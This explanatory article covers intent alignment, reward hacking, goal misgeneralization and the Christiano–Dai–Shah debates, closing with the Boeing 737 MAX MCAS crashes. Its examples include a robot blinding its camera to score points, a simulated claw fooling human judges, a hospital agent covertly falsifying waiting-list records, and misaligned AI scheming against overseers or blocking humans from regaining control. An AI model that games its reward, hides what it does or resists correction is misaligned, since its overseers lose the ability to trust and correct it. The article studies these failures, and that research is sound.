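# Intent alignment: when AI systems pursue goals their designers did not intend, and why the accidents grow with capability

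## How an AI system comes to have goals, and what counts as an accident

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is intent-aligned if it is trying to do what its designers or operators want, whether or not it succeeds. Designers build and train the system, and operators give it tasks. The two groups often want the same thing, but not always. The usual wording comes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano's *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018). The key word is "trying", because a system that tries to help and fails has a different fault from one that skilfully does something nobody asked for.

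Capability, or competence, is how well a system can bring about whatever it pursues. Greater capability tends to reduce clumsy mistakes, but it also makes a system that pursues the wrong goal more effective at pursuing it. This is why people who worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI) are interested in intent alignment. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) defines AGI as AI that can apply general skills such as reasoning, memory and planning at or above human level on a wide range of real-world tasks.

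### Training by reward

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which use a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn an input (a camera image, a sentence) into an output (a movement, the next word). Engineers choose a measure of how good the outputs are, and a learning algorithm, rather than a person, adjusts the weights in small steps to improve the score. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026), a set of lecture notes for undergraduates, summarizes machine learning in five steps. The choice of what to minimize or maximize is the step that matters most for goals.

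In reinforcement learning the measure is a reward. The system observes its surroundings, acts, observes the result and acts again. The rule that takes it from observation to action is its policy. A reward function, often a short program but sometimes another trained model, attaches a number to each step. Write $r_t$ for the reward at step $t$ of a trial that lasts $T$ steps, and $\theta$ for the weights. Training then searches for weights that make the expected total reward

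$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T]$$

as large as possible. In practice the algorithm runs many trials, makes the actions that led to high totals more probable, and makes the others less so. The reward shapes the weights, and the weights produce the behaviour. At no point does anyone write a goal into the system.

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, get most of their general knowledge from pre-training, in which they learn from huge quantities of text. Reinforcement learning usually comes afterwards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two common forms. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people's preferences supply the reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits mathematics and programming, the reward comes from checking whether the answer is correct.

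An AI agent is such a model equipped with tools like memory, a web browser and control of a computer. A user states a goal in ordinary language, and the agent plans and acts towards it over many steps, with much less supervision than a chatbot gets. An agent can do damage directly, whereas a chatbot's bad advice does damage only if someone follows it.

### The intended goal, the proxy and the learned goal

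*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) explains many safety problems using an imaginary robot that cleans an office. The designers' intended goal is a clean office. The robot's software can't observe cleanliness directly, so the designers reward a measurable substitute, called a proxy. For example, the robot might earn one point for every minute in which its camera shows no mess.

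In a one-hour trial in an office that needs twenty minutes of cleaning, a robot that cleans up and then stands idle collects 40 points, while a robot that shuts off its camera at the start collects 60. If the robot happens on the camera trick during training, the algorithm will strengthen that behavior because it earns more points, and points are all it optimizes for. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on a proxy in a way that defeats the intended goal.

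A more careful designer could do better than this, but Amodei and colleagues argued that the problem is more general. Sensors give only a partial view of the office. People who could judge the work properly cannot spend hours inspecting it after each of many thousands of trials. And a measure that tracks the goal under ordinary conditions may stop tracking it once a system optimizes hard for it, which economists call Goodhart's law. For example, a cleaning robot's use of bleach may rise and fall with the amount of cleaning it does, but if the robot earns points for using bleach, it may pour the bleach down the drain. Large language models have a similar problem. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), developers have to reduce complex human values to a single score or a pass-or-fail check, which loses part of what people value.

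Real systems have done what the imaginary robot does. Ngo and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used human feedback to train a simulated claw to grab a ball. The policy instead learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball so that it seemed to be grasping the ball, and the human judges rated it highly.

Suppose the designers of the cleaning robot repair their proxy completely, so that inspectors check every office and the reward goes up only when real mess disappears. The robot can still learn the wrong goal. If every mess in the training offices is spilt coffee, a robot that removes mess and a robot that removes brown things earn the same reward. In an office with a leather briefcase on the floor and a puddle of milk beside it, the second robot throws out the briefcase and leaves the milk. A trained system's learned goal is what it actually pursues, judged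 by its behaviour across situations.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the same point with an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which all the doors are red. One possible objective rewards reaching a door, and another rewards reaching anything red. The two are equivalent in the training mazes, so the reward cannot show which one the agent has learned. They would differ in a maze with blue doors or with red objects that are not doors. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses its title as the name for failures in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one, and stresses that this can happen even when the designers specified the reward correctly.

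Researchers call the problem of fitting the proxy to the intended goal "outer alignment" and the problem of fitting the learned goal to the proxy "inner alignment". The camera trick is a failure of outer alignment, and the briefcase is a failure of inner alignment.

### Why the training objective is not automatically the goal

Many people find the inner gap harder to believe in, because they expect a system that training has pushed towards reward for millions of steps to end up pursuing reward.

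Hubinger and colleagues point out that after training stops, the system's actions depend on its weights and no longer on the reward function. The designers could delete the reward function and the robot would behave as before. Training selected those weights because they scored well in the training offices, so the robot could have learned any goal that scored well there. Hanada notes that in ordinary pattern recognition, a network that memorizes its training examples answers all of them correctly, but this doesn't guarantee correct answers on new ones. Similarly, a high score in training doesn't guarantee that the learned goal will produce the intended behavior in new situations.

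Human evolution is the standard comparison. Natural selection favoured whatever spread an organism's genes, and it produced humans who like sweet food, sex and company. These likings served reproduction well enough in the environment where humans evolved. But few people care how common their genes are in the population. With contraception available, many choose to have no children, which often suits their own goals but does not spread their genes. Christiano uses the same comparison to argue that one cannot infer a system's motives from its training objective.

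Hubinger and colleagues did not expect the comparison with evolution to survive close scrutiny. They offered it as an evocative analogy and, to some extent, an existence proof, which seems about right. The comparison shows that selection can produce minds whose aims differ from the criterion of selection, but not how often this happens in neural networks. Unlike AI training, evolution had no engineer who could look at the result, change the reward and start again. And because evolution intended nothing, the comparison bears only on the gap between proxy and learned goal.

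### What it means to say that a machine has a goal

To say that the floor-cleaning robot has the goal of removing brown things is to summarize what it steers towards across many situations. If the brown thing moves, the robot changes course, and if a chair is in the way, it goes round. The word "goal" comes from human psychology, but using it here doesn't imply that the robot is conscious or feels a desire. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of describing a system the intentional stance, which means treating the system as if it had beliefs and desires because that is the most effective way to predict what it will do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the stance as a practical strategy that assumes nothing about the system's real nature.

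*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) discusses a more exact definition of goal-directedness by MacDermott and colleagues. Under this definition, a system is goal-directed towards some way of scoring outcomes to the extent that assuming it is maximizing that score predicts its choices well. For example, a mouse that wanders through a maze at random gets the lowest mark for cheese-seeking, while one that takes the single best route to the cheese, wherever the cheese is, gets the highest.

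Rajcic and Søgaard object that in a maze without cheese, every route is as good as every other, so wandering and seeking look the same. Even when a mouse is clearly seeking something, its behavior can fit several goals, such as this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because the result depends on how the observer has set up the model. This is a good objection to using a single number for how goal-directed a machine is, but a weaker one to comparing two specific candidate goals. A robot that removes mess would act differently in the room with the briefcase from one that removes brown things, so we can put the robot there and watch. The test may not show whether its goal is brown things or brownish things, but that difference matters little if the robot would remove the briefcase either way.

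A harder problem is that behaviour reflects beliefs as well as goals. If the robot drives past a coffee stain, it may not have the goal of removing stains, or it may have mistaken the stain for a shadow. With animals, an observer can usually guess the goal (food, escape, a mate) and infer the belief from it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that with language models both are often in doubt, so many combinations of goal and belief fit the same behaviour. A capable system with the wrong goal may also behave well because good behaviour happens to serve that goal, which is why *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) treats behavioural success as a weaker sign of alignment as capability grows.

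Ngo and colleagues use a definition that goes beyond behaviour. A policy has an internally represented goal if it consistently picks actions by predicting whether they will lead to certain favoured outcomes. Many useful things don't meet this definition, such as the bottle cap that Hubinger and colleagues mention. The cap reliably keeps water in the bottle because its designer searched for a way to do that, but the cap itself does no searching. Some neural networks may also work more like this than like planners.

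### Accidents, mistakes and misuse

Amodei and colleagues used "accident" for cases in which a designer had a task in mind but the system produced harmful and unexpected results. In this report, an accident is harm that neither the designers nor the users intended, whatever the system itself was trying to do. Misuse is harm that a user intended and the system helped to cause, as when a tenant tells the cleaning robot to soak a rival's computers.

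The type of accident depends on what the system was trying to do. Suppose a cleaning robot switches off its camera and fails to mop up a leak, which ruins the floor. The robot was not trying to do what its designers wanted, so the accident is an intent failure. If the robot instead pushes a wet mop into an electrical socket because it has never come across sockets, it was trying to clean but did not know enough. This accident is a mistake, which means it came from ignorance, false information or lack of skill.

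Some cases are hard to classify as either a mistake or a wrong goal. For example, the robot knocks over a vase because the shortest route to the dirt runs through it. It may not have realized that people mind about vases, or its goal may have given vases no weight. One way to find out is to supply the missing knowledge. The robot made a mistake if it goes around the vase once it understands the owner's wishes, but it has the wrong goal if it understands them and still takes the short route.

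Google DeepMind makes nearly the same distinctions. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) call harm misalignment when a system knowingly causes it against the developer's intent, and a mistake when the system did not know it would cause harm. For example, an agent running a power grid makes a mistake if it burns out a transmission line without knowing that the line needed maintenance. They interpret "knowingly" broadly enough to cover even an instinctive bias from training, and they warn that real events will often mix their categories.

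They also leave mistakes out of their plan, because they expect severe harm from AI mistakes to be much less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment. A mistake involves no adversary, so ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and gradual release, should work on it about as well as it works on human mistakes. This argument depends on people actually doing the testing, but it does identify a real difference between mistakes and intent failures. One of their remedies for mistakes is to make the system more capable, and Ngo and colleagues show why that can make an intent failure worse. Suppose a system plans with two learned parts, one that predicts the results of each action and one that scores those results. Better predictions lead to fewer blunders, but if the scoring is wrong, they also lead to more competent plans for reaching the wrong result.

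### Krueger's objection

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), the machine-learning researcher David Krueger argued that the terms "accident" and "misuse" misdescribe most of the danger AI poses to human survival (existential risk, or "x-risk"). He considers that danger largely structural, like climate change. Companies race one another, talk themselves into cutting corners, and accept some risk to everybody in exchange for a large benefit to themselves. In his view, "misuse" wrongly implies that someone wanted a catastrophe, which hardly anyone does, while calling the outcome an "accident" excuses developers who "should have known better" by implying that no one could have foreseen it.

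In the discussion under the post, Rob Bensinger added his own complaint that "accident" sounds minor, because people use the word for a broken plate. But he thought the underlying distinction was natural, and others defended it more firmly. Steven Byrnes said that newcomers tend to assume any talk of AI catastrophe is about people who want to cause one, and that some word has to mark the possibility that the people who switched the system on wanted nothing of the sort. He also denied that the word excuses anyone. Americans speak of the Three Mile Island accident, and the official inquiry into that nuclear failure assigned plenty of blame. Rohin Shah, the lead author of the Google DeepMind paper, thought "structural" was more forgiving, because it suggests that no particular person or organization did wrong. Krueger called this a good point, though he worried that talk of accidents makes the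 solution look like a matter of developers taking more care, when their incentives push them to take less.

Krueger and Byrnes disagreed less than the post's title suggests. Krueger explained that he objected mainly to using the two words as a dichotomy, and Byrnes agreed that they do not cover every case. If two countries each send an AGI to war and humanity dies in the crossfire, both systems may have done what their operators asked, and neither "accident" nor "misuse" describes the result very well. They did not settle whether harm that people foresaw can count as an accident. Krueger said that a known side effect cannot. When the question is only what a system was trying to do, it is simpler to say that it can, and to call harm unintended if nobody sought it, even if many people foresaw it. Calling harm an accident in this sense does not imply anything about blame, and an accident can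 still have structural causes. For example, competition causes an intent failure when a company ships the cleaning robot early to beat a rival, without ever having tested it in a room with a briefcase.

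## Paul Christiano's definition of intent alignment and the dispute over it

Christiano calls an AI, A, aligned with its operator, H, if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." He had in mind something like a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to do what H wants. According to *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, such an assistant can still misunderstand an instruction, fail to foresee a side effect, or not realize that H would mind one. It can even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. Learning more about the world or about H would make the assistant better at its job but no more aligned, because the definition covers only motives, not knowledge or ability.

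Suppose A goes to the shop to buy apples because it believes H likes them, but H prefers oranges. Christiano counts A as aligned. The sentence "A is trying to do what H wants" is ambiguous here. On the *de re* reading, it means that A is trying to get the particular thing H wants, oranges, which is false. On the *de dicto* reading, which Christiano intends, it means that A is aiming at whatever H wants, which can be true even though A is wrong about what that is. A shopper with this aim will switch to oranges on learning that H prefers them, unlike one who simply likes buying apples.

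An aligned AI shopping for H might also ask what H wants. Christiano expects it to decide whether to ask by weighing how much the choice matters to H, how confident it is in its guess, and how annoying the question would be. It can misjudge this too, for example by wrongly thinking that H does not want to be interrupted.

Christiano deliberately left some problems out of his definition, including containment and working out what is right or good. He had earlier written about "the AI control problem", a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. That problem covers every way of coping with an AI whose preferences may differ from its operator's, including locking it in a very secure box, whereas alignment means avoiding the difference in preferences. By 2021, in an interview with Daniel Filan, Christiano was calling his version "intent alignment" to be more specific.

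### What "trying" and "wants" mean

Christiano called his definition "extremely imprecise" and hoped that a more exact concept would emerge as the field progressed. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of alignment, offered a hard case for the word "trying". In inverse reinforcement learning, a system observes people's behaviour and infers a reward function that would explain it. If the system's assumptions about how people act are bad enough, it will infer an entirely wrong reward and pursue that. One could say that the system is trying to do what the user wants but is wrong about what that is, or that it is optimizing something unrelated to what the user wants. Kosoy concluded that intent alignment depends on how we interpret an algorithm as well as on the algorithm itself.

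As with the cleaning robot and the vase, one can supply the missing knowledge and see whether the system changes course. But if its assumptions are so rigid that no objection from the user could change its behavior, calling the error a mistake has little practical meaning. Many systems will probably fall between these two cases.

Christiano thought "what H wants" was an even bigger problem than "trying". The computer engineer Wei Dai pointed out that people normally use "want" for their current understanding of what they want, which may be mistaken, but Christiano meant something more idealized. He would say an assistant made a mistake if it got you what you asked for but didn't mention a fact that would have completely changed your mind. He did not say exactly how far the idealization goes, and he considered spelling it out part of the alignment problem.

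The definition also stops making sense for very weak systems. Christiano's example is an assistant that cannot recognize or communicate with H. Rohin Shah's is a program that recognizes handwritten digits, which is useful but isn't "trying" to help anyone. In the same discussion, Shah said that probably all deep learning systems at the time were too weak for it to make sense to talk about their motives. That claim is harder to defend for current AI agents.

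### Shah's case for separating motive from competence

Some readers valued Christiano's post mainly for a comment in which Shah explained why one might single out motives. Everyone in the field wants AI systems that do what people want. One way to divide the work is to define the desired behaviour, for instance with a utility function that scores every possible outcome, and then build a system that optimizes for it. Shah called this the definition-optimization decomposition. Christiano's definition suggests dividing the work into motivation and competence instead. Designers would get the system to try to do what people want and make it capable enough to succeed.

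Shah preferred this division largely because he expected slight failures to do less harm under it. A powerful optimizer with a slightly wrong definition searches for whatever scores highest under that definition, and Goodhart's law suggests that the result could be very bad. A well-motivated system with too little competence also makes errors, but Shah expected most of them to be small and much less likely to cause human extinction. He allowed for the exception Christiano had mentioned, in which a well-meaning AI builds an unaligned successor.

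He was also fairly optimistic about systems whose motives are slightly off. Shah suggested that corrigibility, a system's willingness to let people correct it, might have something like a basin of attraction. A system that mostly wants to help would help people find and repair its remaining faults, much as a ball that starts near the bottom of a bowl rolls the rest of the way. He hoped this was true but had no experiments to support it.

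Shah also argued from the example of human beings. We can easily imagine a person who sincerely tries to help us, but not one who knows how to derive the best possible behaviour for our goals, let alone carry it out. So some minds seem to have already solved the problem of motivation. Focusing on motivation also leaves room for a system to ask questions and take advice while it works, which is awkward to describe if the designers have to fix a definition in advance. And years of modelling AI systems as maximizers of a utility function had produced many negative results and few positive ones.

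Shah admitted that his preferred division was informal and that researchers had done little work with it. Many of them would also say that any sufficiently intelligent system will act like a utility maximizer, so the old problems will return, but Shah did not find that argument compelling.

Dai also objected that motivation and competence don't separate cleanly. If you find a better utility function, you can plug it into a stronger optimizer. But if you solve motivation by building a perfect imitation of a person who wants to help, the imitation is only as clever as the person, and there is no obvious way to transfer its motives into something cleverer. Shah agreed that this was a drawback. Christiano replied that the AI systems people will probably build don't fit the split between definition and optimization either. This seems right for neural networks, since nobody writes a goal into them.

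Dai then imagined giving the human imitation access to an oracle, a superintelligent system that answers questions. The imitation carelessly asks an unsafe question, the oracle starts optimizing for something harmful, and the world ends. Shah first called this a failure of competence, because the imitation meant well and didn't foresee the result. Dai objected that once the oracle started pursuing something harmful, the system as a whole was no longer trying to do what H wanted. Shah then said that the combination has no single motive. Christiano answered that the combination is not aligned in situations where the imitation would ask such questions. A system can therefore be aligned in some situations and unaligned in others, so anyone who claims that an AI is aligned needs to say in which situations.

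### Right and wrong goals at low and high competence

If a hospital asks an AI agent to cut waiting times, the right goal is to have patients see a doctor sooner, and the wrong goal is to shorten the waiting times in the hospital's database.

| | Low competence | High competence |
|---|---|---|
| **Right goal:** patients see a doctor sooner | The agent double-books a clinic, and the staff spend a morning sorting it out. | Patients see a doctor sooner. |
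| **Wrong goal:** the database shows shorter waits | The agent deletes half the waiting list, and the staff notice the same day. | The agent alters the records so carefully that nobody notices for months, while sick people go untreated. |

Greater competence helps in the top row and hurts in the bottom row. A little algebra shows what this depends on. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent achieves what it is pursuing. Say that success is worth $B$ to the hospital if the goal is right and costs it $D$ if the goal is wrong, and that a bungled attempt costs $M$ either way. The expected values are

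$$V_{\text{right}} = pB - (1-p)M, \qquad V_{\text{wrong}} = -pD - (1-p)M.$$

With $B = 10$, $M = 1$ and $D = 20$, raising $p$ from 0.1 to 0.9 improves the result for the agent with the right goal from 0.1 to 8.9 and worsens it for the agent with the wrong goal from −2.9 to −18.1. In general, greater competence worsens the result in the bottom row whenever $D$ is larger than $M$, meaning the agent would do more damage by succeeding than by failing.

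So the argument depends on several premises. The wrong goal has to conflict seriously with what people want. If the agent's only odd goal is to write dates in an unusual format, getting better at it does little harm. The goal also has to stay wrong as the agent improves. A more capable agent will better understand what the hospital wants, but that does not by itself make the agent want it. And the agent has to get better at hiding what it does faster than the staff get better at catching it.

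The top row also assumes that $M$ stays small. People give bigger jobs to more capable systems, and errors in those jobs can kill hundreds of people even when no system has a wrong goal, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX. The table therefore doesn't prove that aligned systems become safe as they improve. The bottom row has some experimental support, because in some simulations more skilful agents did worse on the real objective.

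In the interview with Filan, Christiano explained why he thinks $D$ could be enormous. Filan asked how a misaligned AI would be much worse than a really bad employee. Christiano accepted the comparison but said that with machines doing nearly all the important thinking, it would be as if there were ten bad employees for every human being. People might have nobody else to delegate to, because nothing else would be as efficient. They might also discover the problem only after the AI systems had become powerful enough to stop them from taking the work back. By default he pictured humans gradually losing track of what was going on, like a rich man whose subordinates accept his instructions but never carry them out. He did not necessarily expect a war. He guessed that the risk of failing to align AI makes the future 10 or 20 percent worse in expectation.

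### Wei Dai's objection

Dai thought the distinction between motivation and competence could be useful, but he objected to the suggestion, in both Shah's comment and Christiano's post, that the urgent problems fall under motivation. Some problems he considered crucial, such as helping people understand their own values and defending those values against manipulation, had ended up under "competence", where they sounded less important.

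Dai was especially worried about well-meaning AIs corrupting human values by accident. Machine-learning systems often behave badly in situations unlike their training, and he saw no reason to think human values are any more robust. An aligned AI might give people so much power so quickly that their moral development can't keep up. It might offer them entertainment far more addictive than video games or social media. Or, while sincerely trying to help, it might come up with moral arguments that are extremely persuasive but wrong.

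Shah replied that a well-motivated AI would easily realize that it should help people understand their values, and that it should not take irreversible, high-impact actions until they do. Dai answered that realizing this is easy but actually helping is much harder. He added that what counts as high-impact depends on what you value, so an AI that is very unsure of people's values cannot tell which actions to avoid. Shah compared the AI to an employee who knows which decisions need the manager's approval, and suggested expanding what AIs do gradually so that people have time to work out what they want. He thought the remaining problems mostly called for persuading the people who operate AIs to be careful. Dai wondered why, if people can coordinate so well, they couldn't also delay AI until somebody has solved motivation. Shah answered that it is easier to agree on rules for something new than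 to stop something already under way, although he held this view loosely.

Christiano conceded that it is bad to use a definition to settle priorities implicitly, and that he shouldn't have called the excluded problems "much less urgent" in the post. But he still believed alignment was more urgent, for reasons he called entirely quantitative. He put the chance of clearly superhuman AI within 20 years at more than a third, and guessed that in those scenarios misalignment destroys about 20 percent of the value of the future. A third of 20 percent, spread over 20 years, is an expected loss of about 0.3 percent a year. He thought work on how society's values change was perhaps ten times less cost-effective. Dai considered the two dangers comparable, with each above 20 percent if superhuman AI arrives in that period.

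Dai and Christiano disagreed less about what to do. Dai estimated that about twenty people were working full-time on AI motivation and nobody on the corruption of values. He said that even if the corruption of values were a ten times smaller risk, about two people should be working on it. Christiano was happy with a ratio of ten to one. In 2021 he told Filan that, among the risks of the transition to AI other than alignment, he was most scared that humanity's own thinking about what it wants would go wrong. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, raise a similar worry about systems that do what people intend.

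Dai's examples are also a problem for the claim that an aligned system's errors are mostly small. A wrong moral argument does more damage when a more persuasive assistant makes it, so competence makes this kind of error in the top row of the table worse. We can't judge how much harm such an error will do from the fact that it is classed as a mistake.

Kosoy made a related criticism, arguing that a well-intentioned AI with a flawed way of forming beliefs could produce a sophisticated plan that is catastrophic for the user, for instance because it believes it is living in a simulation. Shah agreed that this was possible in theory but saw no argument that it was more likely than an AI pursuing the wrong goal. Kosoy replied that an unlikely risk can still be urgent if it is large and would take a long time to solve.

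### Rival definitions of alignment

Part of the dispute was over what "alignment" should mean. In *AI alignment* (2015), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used it for the whole problem of developing advanced AI systems "such that running them produces good outcomes in the real world." Under this definition, an AI that means well but causes a disaster still has an alignment problem. Dai preferred this broad meaning, believed that it came first, and feared that readers would confuse it with the narrow one. Someone who heard that researchers were optimistic about "alignment" in the narrow sense might think they were optimistic about the whole problem.

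Christiano pointed to an early MIRI document, the *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, which called a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals". He considered this basically the same as his own definition. Dai disagreed. If H is wrong about his own values and wants something harmful, an AI that tries to do it would be aligned on Christiano's definition but would not be pursuing a beneficial goal. Christiano said the difference mostly disappears if "wants" has the idealized meaning he intended. He also objected that the broad definition does not separate alignment from capability, since almost any improvement in an AI's ability to predict the world could lead to better outcomes. Yudkowsky's article gives some support to each side. It covers the whole field, including debates over how fast AI will improve, but it also explains the word by comparing an AI to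 a rocket that somebody has to point in the right direction.

Christiano suggested "beneficial AI" for the broad problem and "AI alignment" for the narrow one. Dai was willing to accept these terms if everyone else did, but they didn't. Joe Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem*, looks for a moderate standard for what counts as a solution. He thinks it isn't enough to build an AGI that can perform one spectacular technical feat with a less than 50% chance of killing everyone. But he doesn't require confidence that a solution will work for the most intelligent systems that physics allows.

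By 2026 the meaning of "alignment" had broadened further. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, distinguish three ideals that people call alignment. "Task reliability" means a system does what people want it to do. "Social judiciousness" means it doesn't create or worsen harmful trends in society. "Takeover avoidance" means it doesn't optimize for undesirable effects in the real world. A system that recommends videos and maximizes clicks, exactly as its designers wished, is reliable at its task, but it isn't socially judicious if it makes its users addicted or polarized.

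These ideals can conflict. Language models sometimes make things up, and reducing this makes them less likely to spread misinformation. But Jha and colleagues note that people who fear a takeover may object, because a misaligned system that understands its situation better can scheme more effectively against its overseers. They did not measure how often this happens, but proposed it as a question for experiments. The conflict is at least possible because better knowledge moves a system to the right in the table, whichever row it is in.

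### How alignment and safety come apart

Evan Hubinger, the lead author of the paper on learned optimization, tried to make room for both the broad and the narrow meaning. He calls an agent impact-aligned if it takes no actions that we would judge to be bad, dangerous or catastrophic. Intent alignment is one ingredient of this, and the other is capability robustness, which means that the agent remains good at pursuing its objective in situations unlike its training. His scheme connects these terms with outer and inner alignment:

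- Outer alignment and objective robustness together give intent alignment. Objective robustness means that the agent's apparent objective fits the one it was trained on, and inner alignment is one way to get it.
- Intent alignment and capability robustness together give impact alignment.

The implications hold in only one direction, so an agent might be harmless without meeting all these conditions. Hubinger also defines intent alignment differently from Christiano. He calls an agent intent-aligned if pursuing the objective its behaviour suggests, without making any mistakes, would have an impact-aligned result.

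One reader pointed out that the answer may depend on how powerful the agent is. A weak robot that wants to beat you at chess looks for good moves and seems aligned. A stronger robot with the same objective might work out how to drug your tea. This matters for the table as well, because a wrong goal can look like the right one until the system is competent enough to act on the difference. Shah objected that he expected performance to improve smoothly with more data and computing power, without a clear line between robust objectives and robust capabilities. Kosoy said she could not see in what sense a well-meaning researcher who unknowingly builds a dangerous AI lacks capability robustness.

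Steven Byrnes, who studies AGI that would work like the human brain, defines alignment and safety separately. He calls an AGI aligned if its motivations are what its designers intended, and safe if its actual behaviour doesn't lead to a catastrophic accident. Brain-like AGIs could want things in the ordinary sense, so he has less trouble with the word "trying".

An AGI can be aligned but unsafe. Byrnes borrows an example from John Wentworth in which people ask an AGI to design a fusion power plant and forget to ask whether the design also makes nuclear weapons easier to build. The AGI does what they intended, but the danger comes from something they failed to consider. An AGI can also be safe but unaligned. You could run one in a sealed box at the bottom of the ocean, then cut the power and destroy the box unopened, but nobody would pay for something so useless. Once people read the AGI's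 answers and act on them, the box no longer fully isolates it. Byrnes thinks an AGI that knows only mathematics, or AI that works only as a tool, would also be too limited to help when somebody else builds a dangerous AGI. He still supports building better boxes as an extra layer of protection, especially early in training, when an AGI's motives are still changing.

Byrnes concludes that alignment is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety, strictly speaking, but is close to being both. He thinks it is nearly sufficient because people could ask an aligned AGI to help them clarify what it should be doing, and so avoid errors like the one with the power plant. He acknowledges that this might fail if people learn to build AGIs that sincerely try to solve technological problems but not AGIs that sincerely try to help people think about the future and their own values.

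## Accidents without a wrong goal: the Boeing 737 MAX and coding agents that deleted data

Byrnes's claim that alignment is nearly sufficient for safety still allows for accidents caused by mistakes, and two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX suggest how serious these can be. In October 2018 and March 2019, flight-control software acted on false sensor readings, as it was designed to, and pushed the planes' noses down. The two crashes killed all 346 people on board.

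### What the software did

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing's tests showed that the engines tended to raise the nose when the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) was already high. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, which tilts the horizontal stabilizer (the small wing at the tail) to bring the nose down. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) on the first crash, by Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT), gives two reasons for MCAS. Certification rules did not allow the controls to become lighter as the plane approached a stall, and Boeing wanted the MAX to handle so much like its predecessor that pilots would need no simulator training.

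MCAS activated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted. The plane had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight. On Lion Air flight 610, which left Jakarta on 29 October 2018, MCAS used the left sensor. A repair shop had miscalibrated this sensor, and it read about 21 degrees higher than the right one.

Once the flaps were up, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The captain brought it back up with a switch on the control wheel. Boeing had designed MCAS to reset when a pilot released this switch and to act again five seconds later if the sensor reading was still high. The reading stayed high, so MCAS pushed again. Each push started from the stabilizer's current position, so the pushes added up when the pilots only partly reversed them. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment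 Process* (2019) reports more than twenty pushes in about six minutes.

The captain reversed most of these nose-down pushes and then handed the controls to the first officer. The next push moved the stabilizer by two degrees, and the first officer reversed only 0.2 degrees of that. He was soon pulling on the control column with about 100 pounds of force, but the plane kept descending and crashed, killing all 189 people on board. Pulling the column back normally interrupts automatic nose-down commands, but Boeing had designed the plane to disable this safeguard whenever MCAS was active, because it would have stopped MCAS from working.

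Neither the pilots' manuals nor their training mentioned MCAS. The control column vibrated to warn the crew of a stall, and they also received alerts about airspeed and altitude. An alert that the two sensors disagreed might have helped, but a software error made it work only on planes with an optional display, which Lion Air had not chosen. A different crew had dealt with the same fault on the plane's previous flight. They took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to understand the problem, then switched off the electric motor that moves the stabilizer and landed safely.

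Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019 with 157 people on board. Its left sensor suddenly read 59 degrees higher than the right one, probably because a bird had broken it. The NTSB pointed out in its comments on Ethiopia's final report that, before the crash, Boeing had sent information about MCAS to every airline that flew the plane. The crew switched off the stabilizer motor, but this left the plane trimmed nose-down and hard to hold level. The flight data suggest that they switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

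French investigators from the BEA helped with the Ethiopian inquiry. In *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines*, they agree that MCAS contributed to the crash but also criticize the crew for leaving the engines at take-off thrust until the plane was flying so fast that the controls became too heavy to move. They add that the airline had passed on Boeing's information without a way to check whether pilots had read and understood it.

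Boeing's safety assessment had assumed that pilots would notice an unwanted push and fully correct it within seconds. The company's simulator tests reproduced the push but not the sensor failure that might cause one, so pilots faced none of the other alarms such a failure would set off. The tests covered a movement of 0.6 degrees, but MCAS could move the stabilizer by 2.5 degrees at low speed. Boeing's engineers discussed repeated pushes but judged them no worse than a single push because they expected pilots to undo each one. They rated the hazard "major", two levels below "catastrophic". That rating did not require the kind of analysis that could have exposed the danger of relying on one sensor.

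### Was MCAS an aligned system?

MCAS could be called an aligned system that killed people. Its designers wanted it to lower the nose when the angle of attack was too high, and it did so when the data it received showed a high angle.

MCAS was not an AI, but Boeing could in principle have given the same job to a neural network, and a false reading could have misled the network too. MCAS is a clearer example than a neural network would be, because engineers wrote its rule themselves and it had no hidden learned goal. For the same reason, the crashes are not evidence of how likely a trained system is to have the right goal.

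The aircraft as a whole was misaligned only in the broad sense that covers any system with a terrible outcome. The sensor was part of the aircraft, so if we treat the aircraft as a single system, the error was inside the system and not in its input. But the error still wasn't a wrong goal, because a miscalibrated sensor has no goal.

The third objection is that the designers would have wanted MCAS to ignore the reading. Boeing's later redesign supports this. The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), describes new software that compares both sensors, pushes only once each time the angle becomes high, and always leaves the pilots enough control to recover. But under Christiano's definition, not knowing what the designers would want does not make a system misaligned, just as it doesn't for the shopper who buys apples.

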